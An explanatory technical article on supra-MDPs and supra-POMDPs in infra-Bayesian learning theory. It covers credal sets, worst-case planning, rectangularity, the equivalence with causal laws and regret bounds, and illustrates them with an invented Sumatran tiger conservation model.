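# Supra-MDPs and supra-POMDPs in infra-Bayesian learning theory

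## What are supra-MDPs and supra-POMDPs, and what can they represent?

A supra-MDP models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions in a world it can only partly describe. It is a variant of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions in reinforcement learning. It replaces the MDP's exact probabilities for the next state with a set of candidate probability distributions, and the agent plans for the one that would be worst for it. A supra-POMDP is a supra-MDP with hidden states, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but need not reveal it.

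Both models belong to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts online as Diffractor) began to publish in 2020. It grew out of Kosoy's research agenda for AI alignment, which aims in part to prove statements about how a learning system will behave in an unknown environment. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), an early summary, presents the theory as groundwork for reinforcement learning when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Brittany Gelb later rewrote the material for newcomers in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part sequence on the Alignment Forum that introduces supra-MDPs in its fourth part.

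### Ordinary decision processes and realizability

An MDP consists of six things, (S, s₀, A, T, L, γ). S is a set of states, s₀ the starting state and A a set of actions. The transition kernel T : S × A → ΔS takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states (ΔS stands for the set of all such distributions). The loss function L : S × A → [0,1] scores how bad it is to take a given action in a given state, and the discount γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much the future counts. At each step the agent sees the state s, picks an action a and incurs the loss L(s,a), and the next state comes from T(s,a). The agent wants a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that keeps down the expected value of

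(1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ L(sₜ, aₜ),

where the factor 1 − γ merely holds the total between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to the inputs of T. Only the current state and action affect the probabilities of what comes next; how the system arrived there makes no difference.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent does not see the state. A map B : S → O turns each state into an observation, and the agent chooses actions based on its past actions and observations. The starting state may be random. Textbooks usually let the observation be random given the state, but a deterministic map is equally general, because one can always enlarge the state to include the observation.

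The agent rarely knows T in advance, so a Bayesian agent starts with a class of hypotheses, each a complete description of an environment, and a prior over them. If the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero, learning theorists call the situation realizable and say that the prior has a grain of truth. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then guarantees that the agent's predictions come to match what happens under the policy it follows. If the true environment has probability zero, this guarantee no longer holds.

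How much this matters depends on the case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first post in Gelb's sequence, illustrates this with an agent that watches a series of coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the agent gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip is heads. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the estimate converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate converges to 1/2, which is wrong but is the best any fixed bias can do. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. However much data it has, at the end of each long run the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, and that side never appears in the next run, which is twice as long.

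In practice, the prior will probably lack a grain of truth. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact Markov description of the physical world would need an astronomically large state space, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's own. The presence of other agents adds to the problem. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself fall outside H. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's hypotheses do not include it.

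Gelb goes further, arguing that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more complex than itself, a limit the post calls irreflexivity. One reader objected in the comments that learning does not always require simulation. For example, a learner might consider two hypotheses about a number assigned to each graph: that it is the size of the largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another), or that it is the size of the largest independent set (a set of points with no joins between them). Both sizes are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can tell the hypotheses apart with one query about a graph in which every point connects to every other. A reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It argued against realizability on the ground that nobody is likely to find a hypothesis class that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains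 an exact description of the universe. This argument seems sounder because it doesn't depend on a general claim about what a learner can simulate.

### Credal sets and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. Kosoy gave a simple example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The world is an infinite string of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. The odd-numbered bits may be anything, even a sequence that no computer could generate. The set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are zero expresses this hypothesis exactly, whereas any single distribution would also assign probabilities to the odd bits.

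A set of this sort is a credal set: a closed, convex set of probability distributions, any of which may be the true one. "Closed" means that the set contains its own limit points, and "convex" means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Convexity is reasonable because someone who regards two distributions as possible, with no view on which is likelier, has no reason to rule out a mixture of the two. For example, if an urn holds 100 balls, some red and some black, in unknown proportion, an observer with no grounds for assigning a single probability to drawing red is under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. If the observer learns that at most 25 balls are red, the credal set is every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 1/4. Kosoy and Pathak trace the name "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory to Peter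 Walley. Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism builds on this older work on "imprecise probability".

An ordinary expected loss needs one distribution. For a credal set Θ, infra-Bayesians use the worst case:

E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of E_θ[L].

A bet that loses one dollar on red has a maximum expected loss of 25 cents if the urn holds 100 balls and at most 25 are red. Adding all mixtures of the distributions in a set never changes this maximum, so we can require the set to be convex without affecting the worst-case evaluation of any bet.

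The prefixes come from this formula. "Supra" marks a theory written in terms of losses, where the worst case is a supremum (a maximum, or the value approached when there is no maximum). "Infra" marks one written in terms of rewards, where the worst case is an infimum. Appel and Kosoy work with rewards, so they take a minimum over the same kind of set. Older posts sometimes use "ultra" where newer ones use "supra". For example, *Infra-Bayesian Logic* uses "ultracontribution" for what is now called a supracontribution, a generalised credal set. "Crisp" models use ordinary credal sets, unlike the "fuzzy" supra-POMDPs of *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*.

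AXRP's host Daniel Filan asked Kosoy why the agent should not average over the set and carry on as a Bayesian. Kosoy answered that averaging yields a single distribution again, and with it a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Gelb's post gives an example in which an agent with a single distribution loses money. There are two independent yes-no questions, each with even odds of a yes. Omega, an excellent predictor of both the answers and the agent's bets, chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the agent may decline to bet. Bob the Bayesian holds one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and assumes that his bets influence neither. Whatever that distribution is, he gives one side of any question at least even odds, so he expects to gain at least five cents, and he bets. But whenever Bob would get at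 least one question wrong, Omega asks him one that he would get wrong. He would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his actual expected payoff is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian in the story, starts with a credal set containing every joint distribution in which the answers have the stated odds, with no constraint on Omega's choice. Every way of betting has a negative payoff under some distribution in that set. Declining has a payoff of zero under all of them, so Ingrid declines.

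An infra-Bayesian agent still has a class of hypotheses, and may still put prior weights on them. It still needs one of them to be true, but only in the weaker sense that the hypothesis's set of possibilities includes the real environment. A hypothesis that admits every distribution always meets this requirement, but it guarantees almost nothing. The bet behind the theory is that it is much easier to find a partial description that is true and still specific enough to act on than to find a complete one.

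### The crisp supra-MDP

A crisp supra-MDP is again a tuple (S, s₀, A, T, L, γ), and five of its six entries are what they were before. Only the type of T changes. With □S standing for the set of all credal sets over S, the transition kernel becomes

T : S × A → □S.

Each state-action pair has a credal set of distributions over next states, and the real environment satisfies the model if every transition follows some distribution in the set for that pair. Appel and Kosoy call such a process a robust MDP.

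Gelb's example, adapted from a conservation study by Chadès and colleagues, concerns a population of Sumatran tigers that is either extant or extinct, and starts out extant. Each year, a conservation group that knows the state either manages the population with anti-poaching patrols or does nothing. Under management, the dynamics are fairly predictable, and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.06. Without management, poaching rises, and the extinction risk depends heavily on how well connected the sub-populations are, which is hard to measure and varies with factors such as prey supply. The group's best estimate of the extinction probability is 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%. It believes only that connectivity lies somewhere in that range, so it adopts the whole interval [0.08, 0.2]. Extinction is permanent under either action. T(extant, manage) therefore contains a single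 distribution, while T(extant, do nothing) contains one for each extinction probability in the interval. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every such set has one member.

Infra-Bayesians imagine an opponent, called Nature or "Murphy", who picks the worst distribution in the set. A copolicy is a rule by which Nature picks. Formally, it is a map σ : (A × S)* × A → ΔS, where (A × S)* is the set of all finite records of past actions and states. For every record h and action a, σ(h, a) must belong to T(s, a), where s is the last state in h, or s₀ if h is empty.

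The options T gives Nature are Markov, since they depend only on the current state and action, but Nature's choice among them, σ, can depend on the entire history. In the tiger example, one copolicy sets the risk under neglect at 0.14 every year. Another starts at 0.08 and adds 0.01 each year until it reaches 0.2, as if the prey were slowly disappearing. A third sets the risk at 0.2 if the group also did nothing the year before, and at 0.08 otherwise. The second and third are not MDPs on the two states, but the supra-MDP covers both, along with every other pattern that stays within the interval.

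This freedom is deliberate. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can describe its own movements well with fixed probabilities but needs a set of distributions to describe the people around it. The robot's past dealings with those people may also change their behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. If Nature had to choose once and keep to that choice, the model would fail as soon as someone changed their habits.

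Much of the research on learning concerns the one-state case, where the agent repeatedly picks an action, or "arm", and each arm has a credal set of outcomes. Gelb calls this a supra-bandit. Kosoy (2024) introduced the reward version in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, and later papers renamed it the robust bandit.

### From copolicies to causal laws

To compare supra-MDPs with other hypotheses, the theory needs a common format. In ordinary reinforcement learning that format is the environment, a map μ : (A × O)* × A → ΔO that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the record so far and the latest action. An environment and a policy π together determine a probability distribution over infinite histories, written μ^π. (One obtains the probability of any finite stretch of history by multiplying the probabilities of its steps.)

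A crisp causal law does the same job for a set of environments E. It maps each policy to a credal set over infinite histories:

Λ(π) = the closed convex hull of { μ^π : μ in E },

that is, all the distributions that members of E produce when they meet π, together with their mixtures and limits. Crisp causal laws are the general form of a crisp infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

When the agent observes the state directly, so that S = O, every copolicy is an environment, since both are maps from a record and an action to a distribution over what the agent sees next. The set of all copolicies therefore generates a law. For the tigers, the policy "always manage" yields a single distribution over histories, in which the population survives ten years with probability 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. The policy "never manage" yields a large set of distributions, in which that probability ranges from 0.8¹⁰ to 0.92¹⁰,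 or roughly 11% to 43%.

The construction also works when observations and states differ, provided the agent can always work out the state from the record. The construction then needs two functions that agree with each other, one from records to states and one from sequences of states and actions back to observations. For example, if the agent observes only a dial's clicks and the state is the number of clicks so far, the agent can work out the state from the whole record but not from a single click.

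Not every crisp causal law comes from a supra-MDP. Suppose the group in the tiger example becomes convinced that the yearly risk under neglect is a constant p, unknown but somewhere in [0.08, 0.2]. The corresponding law has one environment for each value of p. If the group never manages, then in each of these environments, and in every mixture of them, the yearly risk to a surviving population stays constant or falls, because survival is evidence of a low p. The risk therefore cannot be 0.08 in the first year and 0.2 in the second. A supra-MDP has to allow that sequence, because each risk occurs for some p and a copolicy may combine them. Enlarging the state to hold the full record does not help, because Nature still chooses afresh at every step. Representing this law requires something that Nature chooses once, at the start, and that the agent cannot see.

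### Hidden states and the equivalence with causal laws

A crisp supra-POMDP supplies it. The tuple is (S, Θ₀, A, O, T, B, L, γ), where T : S × A → □S is set-valued as before, B : S → O gives the observation for each state, and Θ₀ is a credal set over starting states. A copolicy now first picks a distribution from Θ₀, then picks one from T(s, a) whenever the latest state is s and the latest action is a. To model the tigers with a constant risk, let each hidden state consist of the value of p and whether the population is extant, and let Θ₀ contain every distribution over states in which the population is extant. After the start, the transitions are ordinary probabilities and p never changes, so the sequence 0.08 then 0.2 cannot arise.

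This trick generalises to any law. Gelb's sequence proves that crisp supra-POMDPs and crisp causal laws are equivalent, in the sense that each gives rise to the other.

A supra-POMDP can be built from a law Λ using the set E of all environments compatible with Λ. An environment μ is compatible with Λ if μ^π lies in Λ(π) for every policy π. Each state is a pair (μ, h), where μ is in E and h is the history so far. At the start, h is empty and Θ₀ contains every distribution over E, which represents complete Knightian uncertainty about which environment is real. When the agent takes action a in state (μ, h), an observation o is drawn from μ(h, a), the agent sees o, and the state becomes (μ, hao), where hao is h with a and o appended. The transition kernel always returns a single distribution, so nature's only choice is the initial distribution from Θ₀, which contains all the ambiguity in the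 law.

Conversely, a supra-POMDP induces a law in much the same way as a supra-MDP. Each copolicy, together with the observation map B, induces an environment, which gives the probability of the next observation given the actions and observations so far, averaged over the hidden states that could have produced them. The set of environments induced by all copolicies generates the law.

Converting a law to its supra-POMDP and back returns the original law. In the constructed model, a copolicy can only choose a distribution over compatible environments, and a mixture of compatible environments is also compatible, so the conversion adds nothing to the law and removes nothing from it. Converting a supra-POMDP to its law and back generally gives a different supra-POMDP, because many models with different hidden states generate the same law. These results concern only which histories are possible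 and with what probabilities, so they don't depend on the loss function or the discount.

Supra-POMDPs can thus express every crisp hypothesis that the theory admits, but the construction is not a practical way to write one down. The original tiger model has only two states. The environments compatible with its law include every environment that assigns a separately chosen number between 0.08 and 0.2 to each record in which the group neglects a surviving population. The constructed state space is uncountable because it pairs each of these environments with every finite record of actions and observations.

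## How is the best policy found when the model is known?

Suppose the agent knows every set T(s,a) in advance, so it only has to plan. It then plays a zero-sum game against Nature, which gains whatever the agent loses. In state s, the agent picks an action a, and Nature responds by picking a distribution θ from T(s,a). The agent sees the next state, which is drawn from θ, but not θ itself. Its best policy achieves the minimax loss, the lowest expected loss that any policy can guarantee against every copolicy.

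Operations researchers know this game as the robust MDP. Satia and Lave studied a version of it in 1973, and the modern theory dates from the early 2000s, with Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. An analyst who estimates transition probabilities from limited data gets them slightly wrong, and the policy that is optimal for the estimates can do badly under the true probabilities. These researchers therefore put a set of probabilities around each estimate and planned for the worst member of the set. Infra-Bayesians use the sets to cover parts of the world that the agent cannot model at all, but the planning problem is the same.

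### Rectangularity

The standard solution depends on rectangularity, a term Iyengar borrows from the economists Epstein and Schneider. A model is rectangular if Nature's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choices at other states and actions, or its choice when the same state and action come up again. A supra-MDP is rectangular by definition, since copolicies have this freedom.

Some problems lack this property. Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and reveals its colour later. Let b be the share of blue balls in the urn, which can range from 0 to 2/3. The ball is not green with probability 1/3 + b, and a ball that is not green is red with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b). Both expressions contain the same b, so the overall chance of red is always 1/3. If a modeller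 gives each step its own credal set, however, Nature can use b = 2/3 at the first step and b = 0 at the second, which makes red certain. Swapping these values lowers the chance of red to 1/9.

Without rectangularity, even computing a given policy's worst-case reward can be intractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) adapts a proof of this from Goh and coauthors. A walker moves around a network of n points and earns a reward of 1 on each visit to the starting point. The walker has no actions to choose between. Nature sets the probability of each step, but the probabilities of the steps into any point must add up to 1, as must those of the steps out of it, so Nature's choices at different points depend on each other. To keep the reward down, Nature delays each return to the start. The constraint limits the average delay to n steps, and Nature can make every return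 take exactly n steps only if some route passes through every point once and comes back to the start. Deciding whether a network has such a route is NP-hard, so evaluating the policy is too.

*Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, 2001) reported that worst-case planning is NP-hard in general and tractable for convex sets. But nature's set of options in this proof is convex, so convexity is evidently not enough for tractability without rectangularity.

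Memory can also be useful when Nature's choices are tied together. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1, the other leads to a state with reward 0, and the agent then returns to the start. Nature decides only once which action leads to which state. The agent should choose at random the first time, then repeat that action if it gave reward 1 and switch if it didn't. If a supra-MDP allowed each action to lead to either state, the agent would learn nothing from the first try, because Nature could always send it to the state with reward 0.

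### Backward induction

Rectangularity lets the agent solve the game one state at a time. Let V(s) be the minimax loss from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = min over a of [ L(s,a) + γ · max over θ in T(s,a) of E_θ V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. For a finite horizon we set γ = 1, and the V on the right belongs to the following step. At the last step there is no future to consider, so V(s) is the smallest available L(s,a). The agent computes V for every state at the last step, uses the results to compute V one step earlier, and continues back to the start, noting the best action each time. (The recursion displayed in Gelb's sequence omits L(s,a) before the last step, which would make costly actions look free until then.) The resulting policy depends on the current state and the time step but not on the rest of the history.

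For the tigers, let us invent some losses for illustration. A year costs 1 if the population is extinct, whatever the group does. If the population is extant, a year costs 0.2 with management and 0 without. Suppose the group plans for three years:

- In the third year management cannot pay off, so the group does nothing. V is 0 if the tigers are extant and 1 if they are extinct.
- In the second year, neglect costs at worst 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while management costs 0.2 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.26. The group does nothing.
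- In the first year, extinction would cost 2 over the remaining years. Neglect costs at worst 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56, and management costs 0.2 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.2 = 0.508. The group manages.

The only extra work compared with an ordinary MDP is finding the maximum over T(s,a). The quantity to maximise, E_θ V(s′), is a sum of fixed numbers weighted by the probabilities in θ, so it is linear in θ. If T(s,a) is a polytope (a convex set with finitely many corners, such as an interval or a polygon), a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, so the agent only needs to check the corners. In the tiger example, the corners are extinction probabilities of 0.08 and 0.2. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that planning takes K times as much computation when there are K candidate distributions per state and action. When a polytope has too many corners to list, linear programming can find the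 maximum from the constraints that define the polytope. Nilim and El Ghaoui also treat sets with curved boundaries, such as all distributions within a certain relative entropy of an estimate, and show that a bisection search can find the maximum with little extra computation.

They also proved that it makes no difference whether the agent or Nature moves first. Because each action has its own set, Nature can choose its worst reply to each action in advance and gains nothing from seeing what the agent does. The agent gains nothing by randomising. Randomising can help, however, if a single choice by Nature affects several actions at once. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example in which the best stationary policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

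### Discounting and stationary policies

With an infinite horizon, the agent has no last step to work backward from. It can instead start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, and use the result as the next guess. Because of discounting, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique V that satisfies the equation. Iyengar timed this method on random problems with 500 states, ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9. It needed about 150 passes with or without uncertainty in the transition probabilities, but the uncertain version took a little under twice as long to run.

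An action that attains the minimum in the equation depends only on the current state, which suggests that the agent can ignore the time step as well as the history. Appel and Kosoy proved this for crisp supra-MDPs: if S and A are finite and the loss is discounted, there is a stationary optimal policy, one whose action depends only on the current state. Nilim and El Ghaoui had already obtained a similar result for robust MDPs. The infra-Bayesian proof, in *Proof Section to Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, begins by splitting the worst-case expectation at an arbitrary step n:

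E_Λ(π)[L_γ] = E_Λ(πₙ)[ E_Λ(hπ)[L_γ] ].

Here L_γ is the total discounted loss, πₙ is the first n steps of the policy π, and hπ is the continuation of π after the history h. The equation holds because Nature can choose the worst continuation separately for each history.

If the agent follows π for n steps and then switches to a policy that is optimal from the state it has reached, the losses of the first n steps stay the same and the worst-case loss of the remainder cannot rise, so the total cannot rise either. The proof starts with an optimal policy and applies this switch at step 0, then step 1, and so on. Every switch preserves optimality, and in the limit the agent always takes the action that is best for its current state. The limiting policy is still optimal because discounting makes changes at late steps negligible.

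Exact solutions are also feasible. If we list the corners of every T(s,a), the supra-MDP becomes a finite turn-based game for two players. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, showed that for a fixed discount, the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve such games is polynomial in the size of the game and doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved the same for several kinds of set defined by linear constraints, including intervals. These guarantees weaken as γ approaches 1. An algorithm that stayed polynomial for every γ would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which was still an open problem when Zhong and Ye wrote in October 2026.

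### The tigers with an infinite horizon

Let us keep the invented losses and set γ = 0.9. Extinction then costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the group always manages, the loss from an extant population satisfies

V = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × V),

which gives V ≈ 4.81. If the group never manages and the yearly risk is p, then V = 0.9 × (10p + (1 − p)V). This comes to 6.43 for p = 0.2 and 4.19 for p = 0.08. (These totals leave out the factor 1 − γ, so one would divide them by 10 to put them on the scale from 0 to 1.)

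The worst-case agent therefore manages the tigers, while an agent certain that p = 0.08 does nothing. The two policies cost the same when p is about 0.103. Neglecting the tigers for one year and managing them from then on is no better for the worst-case agent, since it could cost 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.81), or about 5.26.

The group would make the same decision if it were convinced that the risk is constant, although no supra-MDP on these two states can express that belief exactly. Iyengar proved that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value whether or not Nature must repeat its choices. Here the worst case for neglect is p = 0.2 every year, and if that is the true risk, no policy can bring the expected loss below 4.81.

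### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

If the risk under neglect is 0.08 every year, managing costs the group about 0.62 more than necessary. The lower end of the interval has no effect on the decision. The group would still manage if the interval ran from 0 to 0.2, even if 0.2 were very unlikely, because a credal set does not record which of its members are more likely. An agent that gave 0.08 a 90% chance and 0.2 a 10% chance, independently each year, would face an average risk of 0.092 and do nothing. Nilim and El Ghaoui had a related worry that intervals and other polytopes could represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They preferred sets derived from the likelihood of the data.

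Planning for the worst case gives a guarantee that holds in every environment the model allows. The group's expected loss is at most 4.81 however the risk varies within the interval, whereas an agent that assumes a risk of 0.08 has an expected loss about 1.62 higher than that if the risk is 0.2. Whether the guarantee is worth a higher average loss depends on whether the agent has good grounds for weights like 90% and 10%. If it does, it should use them, and the credal set was too large to begin with. Otherwise, it has no good reason to expect the lower average loss calculated from those weights.

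Iyengar tested the worst-case policy in simulations of optimal stopping, where the agent decides when to stop a random process and collect a reward. The policy used sets meant to contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. At 95%, the highest level tested, it earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated probabilities were correct, and over 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar suggested that the policies differed in only a few critical states. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, likewise found a much better worst-case travel time in a path-planning problem, even with a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty. A policy designed for the worst case should do better there, so the 15% loss is more informative, though it comes from three runs on randomly generated problems.

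Appel and Kosoy also reply that a learning agent does not stay cautious forever in a benign environment if it has low regret on every hypothesis in its class. Such an agent earns, on average, about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

### Merging states

Supra-MDPs can also simplify an ordinary MDP that is too large to solve. The method is called coarsening. A map c assigns each state of the large MDP to a merged state, and the transition sets of the small model are

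T̃(s̃,a) = closed convex hull of { c∗T(s,a) : c(s) = s̃ },

where c∗ converts a distribution over original states into one over merged states by adding up probabilities. If the large MDP is finite, every T̃(s̃,a) is a polytope, so the methods above apply. Bagnell and colleagues had proposed similar uses of uncertain models in 2001, for processes that are only nearly Markov and for bounding the error when a sensor rounds off a continuous state.

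For example, suppose a tiger population can be connected, fragmented or extinct, with these invented probabilities for a year of neglect:

| From | To connected | To fragmented | To extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Fragmented | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Extinct | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the extinction risk under management is 0.06 for both "connected" and "fragmented" populations, while under neglect it is 0.08 for one and 0.2 for the other. If we merge the two states into "extant", the convex hull of the extinction probabilities under neglect is the interval [0.08, 0.2], so we recover the original tiger model.

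Any loss bound for a policy in the small model also holds when the agent uses that policy in the large one. Given the history of merged states and actions, a surviving population has some probability of being fragmented, and its extinction risk under neglect is the average of 0.08 and 0.2 weighted by that probability. This average lies in the convex hull. It changes with the history, but a copolicy may depend on history, so the large MDP behaves like one of the copolicies that the small model allows.

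The argument requires that the small model never understate a loss. This condition holds if merged states have equal losses for each action, as they do here. Otherwise the modeller can assign the merged state the largest of the original losses. For example, if the loss from patrols is 0.2 a year for a connected population and 0.3 for a fragmented one, the small model has to use 0.3 every year, and the guarantee for always managing rises from 4.81 to about 5.45.

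The bound may be loose even when the losses agree. In the small model, permanent neglect has a loss of up to 6.43, because Nature can treat the population as fragmented every year. In the three-state MDP, fragmented populations often recover, and the loss from permanent neglect is only 5.56 from a fragmented start and 4.66 from a connected one. From a connected start, neglect therefore has a lower loss than constant management (4.81), but an agent that plans with the merged states still chooses to manage.

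## How fast can an agent learn an unknown supra-MDP?

An agent that does not know the sets T(s,a) has to learn while it acts. Theorists measure the cost of learning by the agent's regret. Suppose the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, and the world returns to its starting state after every episode. Let V* be the minimax loss of one episode under the true model. Then

Regret(T) = E[total loss over T episodes] − T · V*.

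From here on, T without arguments is the number of episodes, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. A regret bound must hold for every copolicy the model allows. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average excess loss per episode shrinks to zero. It falls to 0.01 after 10,000 episodes if regret is √T, and after a million episodes if regret is T^(2/3). No algorithm can beat √T in general, because supra-MDPs include ordinary bandits. Kosoy recalls that for every policy there is a bandit with A arms on which the regret is at least √(AT)/10.

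### Why the benchmark is the minimax loss

Research on adversarial learning often uses a more demanding benchmark, the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is the one that would have done best against the opponent's actual choices. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that no algorithm can compete with this policy in long episodes, because the worst-case regret is at least of order min(√(2^H · T), T).

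The proof uses a kind of combination lock. Each step has two states, one on a hidden path and one off it. From the state on the path, one action stays on the path and the other leaves it for good. The right action depends on the state's label and on one bit of a secret string X, which stays the same in every episode. The opponent assigns the labels at random in each episode, so the agent sees a series of coin flips whether or not it is still on the path. Its only useful feedback is the reward at the end, which is high if all its choices were right. With H steps, X has 2^H possible values, so the problem is as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms, yet a policy that knows X can make every choice correctly. With 30 steps, regret grows in proportion to T until the agent has played about a billion episodes. The minimax benchmark avoids the problem because the opponent could have withheld the high reward.

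Competing with worst-case guarantees is demanding because several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent must have low regret on all of them. Suppose the conservation group runs a series of three-year projects, each at a new site with a surviving tiger population, with the same invented losses as in the earlier three-year example. If the risk under neglect can be anything in [0.08, 0.2], the minimax loss is 0.508 per project. If the risk is in fact always 0.08, the narrower hypothesis "exactly 0.08" is also true, and its minimax loss is 0.234. Managing in the first year and doing nothing afterwards then gives an average loss of 0.395. This is below the wide hypothesis's minimax loss, but the regret on the narrow hypothesis is 0.16 per project, so an agent that learns both hypotheses must eventually stop managing.

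### Learning without seeing Nature's choices

The agent cannot learn the sets T(s,a) simply by collecting data, because it never sees Nature's choices. Nature may also leave some of its options unused until late, so an agent that explores for a while and then commits to a policy could do badly for the rest of its life.

With a single state, a simple remedy is for the agent to play the arm with the lowest average loss so far and try the others less and less often. If Nature gives a bad arm low losses at first and then high ones, the arm's average loss rises until the agent switches. The average loss of the arm in use therefore cannot stay above the minimax loss for long.

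The algorithm of Tian and colleagues extends this idea to many states. For each step h and state s, it keeps an estimate V_h(s) of the reward still to come, initially as high as possible, and a set of action probabilities. (They work with rewards of up to 1 per step, which makes no difference to the regret.) After receiving reward r and moving to state s′, the algorithm shifts V_h(s) part of the way towards

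r + V_{h+1}(s′) + a bonus.

The bonus keeps the estimate optimistic and shrinks as the agent visits s more often. The algorithm also raises the probability of actions that lead to high values of r + V_{h+1}(s′). It does not estimate the transition sets.

An earlier version of the method gave too much weight to old observations, and its regret bound grew in proportion to T. Tian and colleagues added a parameter G that controls how strongly the algorithm favours recent ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main terms of their bound are √(GH⁵SAT) + TH/G. Forgetting faster makes the estimates noisier, which increases the first term, but reduces the second. The best choice of G gives a regret of

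Õ(H² · (SAT²)^(1/3))

once T is at least H³SA, where Õ means that the bound leaves out constants and logarithms. The algorithm is efficient and needs memory proportional only to HSA.

The theorem concerns games in which both players move at the same time, whereas Nature sees the agent's action before choosing from T(s,a). We can remove this difference by letting Nature's move be a list of replies, one for each action. There may be vastly many such lists, but the bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has. Another difference remains, because a copolicy may react to earlier events in the same episode. Tian and colleagues' opponent can change its policy between episodes, but within an episode its choices depend only on the step and the current state.

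### A √T bound for supra-MDPs

Appel and Kosoy allow copolicies that depend on the whole history and improve the rate to √T. They treat an entire episode as a single decision, in which the agent chooses a policy π and observes the resulting trajectory. A hypothesis M assigns each π a set M(π) of distributions over trajectories. Their algorithm alternates between estimating these distributions and choosing a policy.

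**Choosing a policy.** A good policy should either earn nearly as much as possible or produce evidence that separates the hypotheses. Foster and colleagues measured this trade-off for ordinary models with the decision-estimation coefficient. It is the largest regret the agent risks on hypotheses too close to its current estimate to tell apart, when it randomises over policies to keep that regret as small as possible.

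For set-valued models, Appel and Kosoy had to change the meaning of "close". They measure the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ by

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

where D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This is zero if Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, an estimated extinction risk of 0.1 is at distance zero from the hypothesis "between 0.08 and 0.2", but not from "exactly 0.08". They also soften the cutoff. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, with half the weight, so the agent keeps some protection against hypotheses that are not quite close enough.

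The resulting coefficient, dec_ε, depends on the permitted distance ε. If β bounds the total squared error of the estimates and α bounds the total amount by which they overstate the reward, then

Regret(T) ≤ 2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where δ is the permitted probability that each of these bounds fails. The coefficient also helps to determine which classes are learnable at all. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q for any q below 1.

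The algorithm gets its estimates from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they fall outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept falling outside a true hypothesis's set, its bettor would reliably profit and end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible. This argument bounds β by ln(2N/δ) for N hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the total squared error is at most about 10, however many episodes the agent plays.

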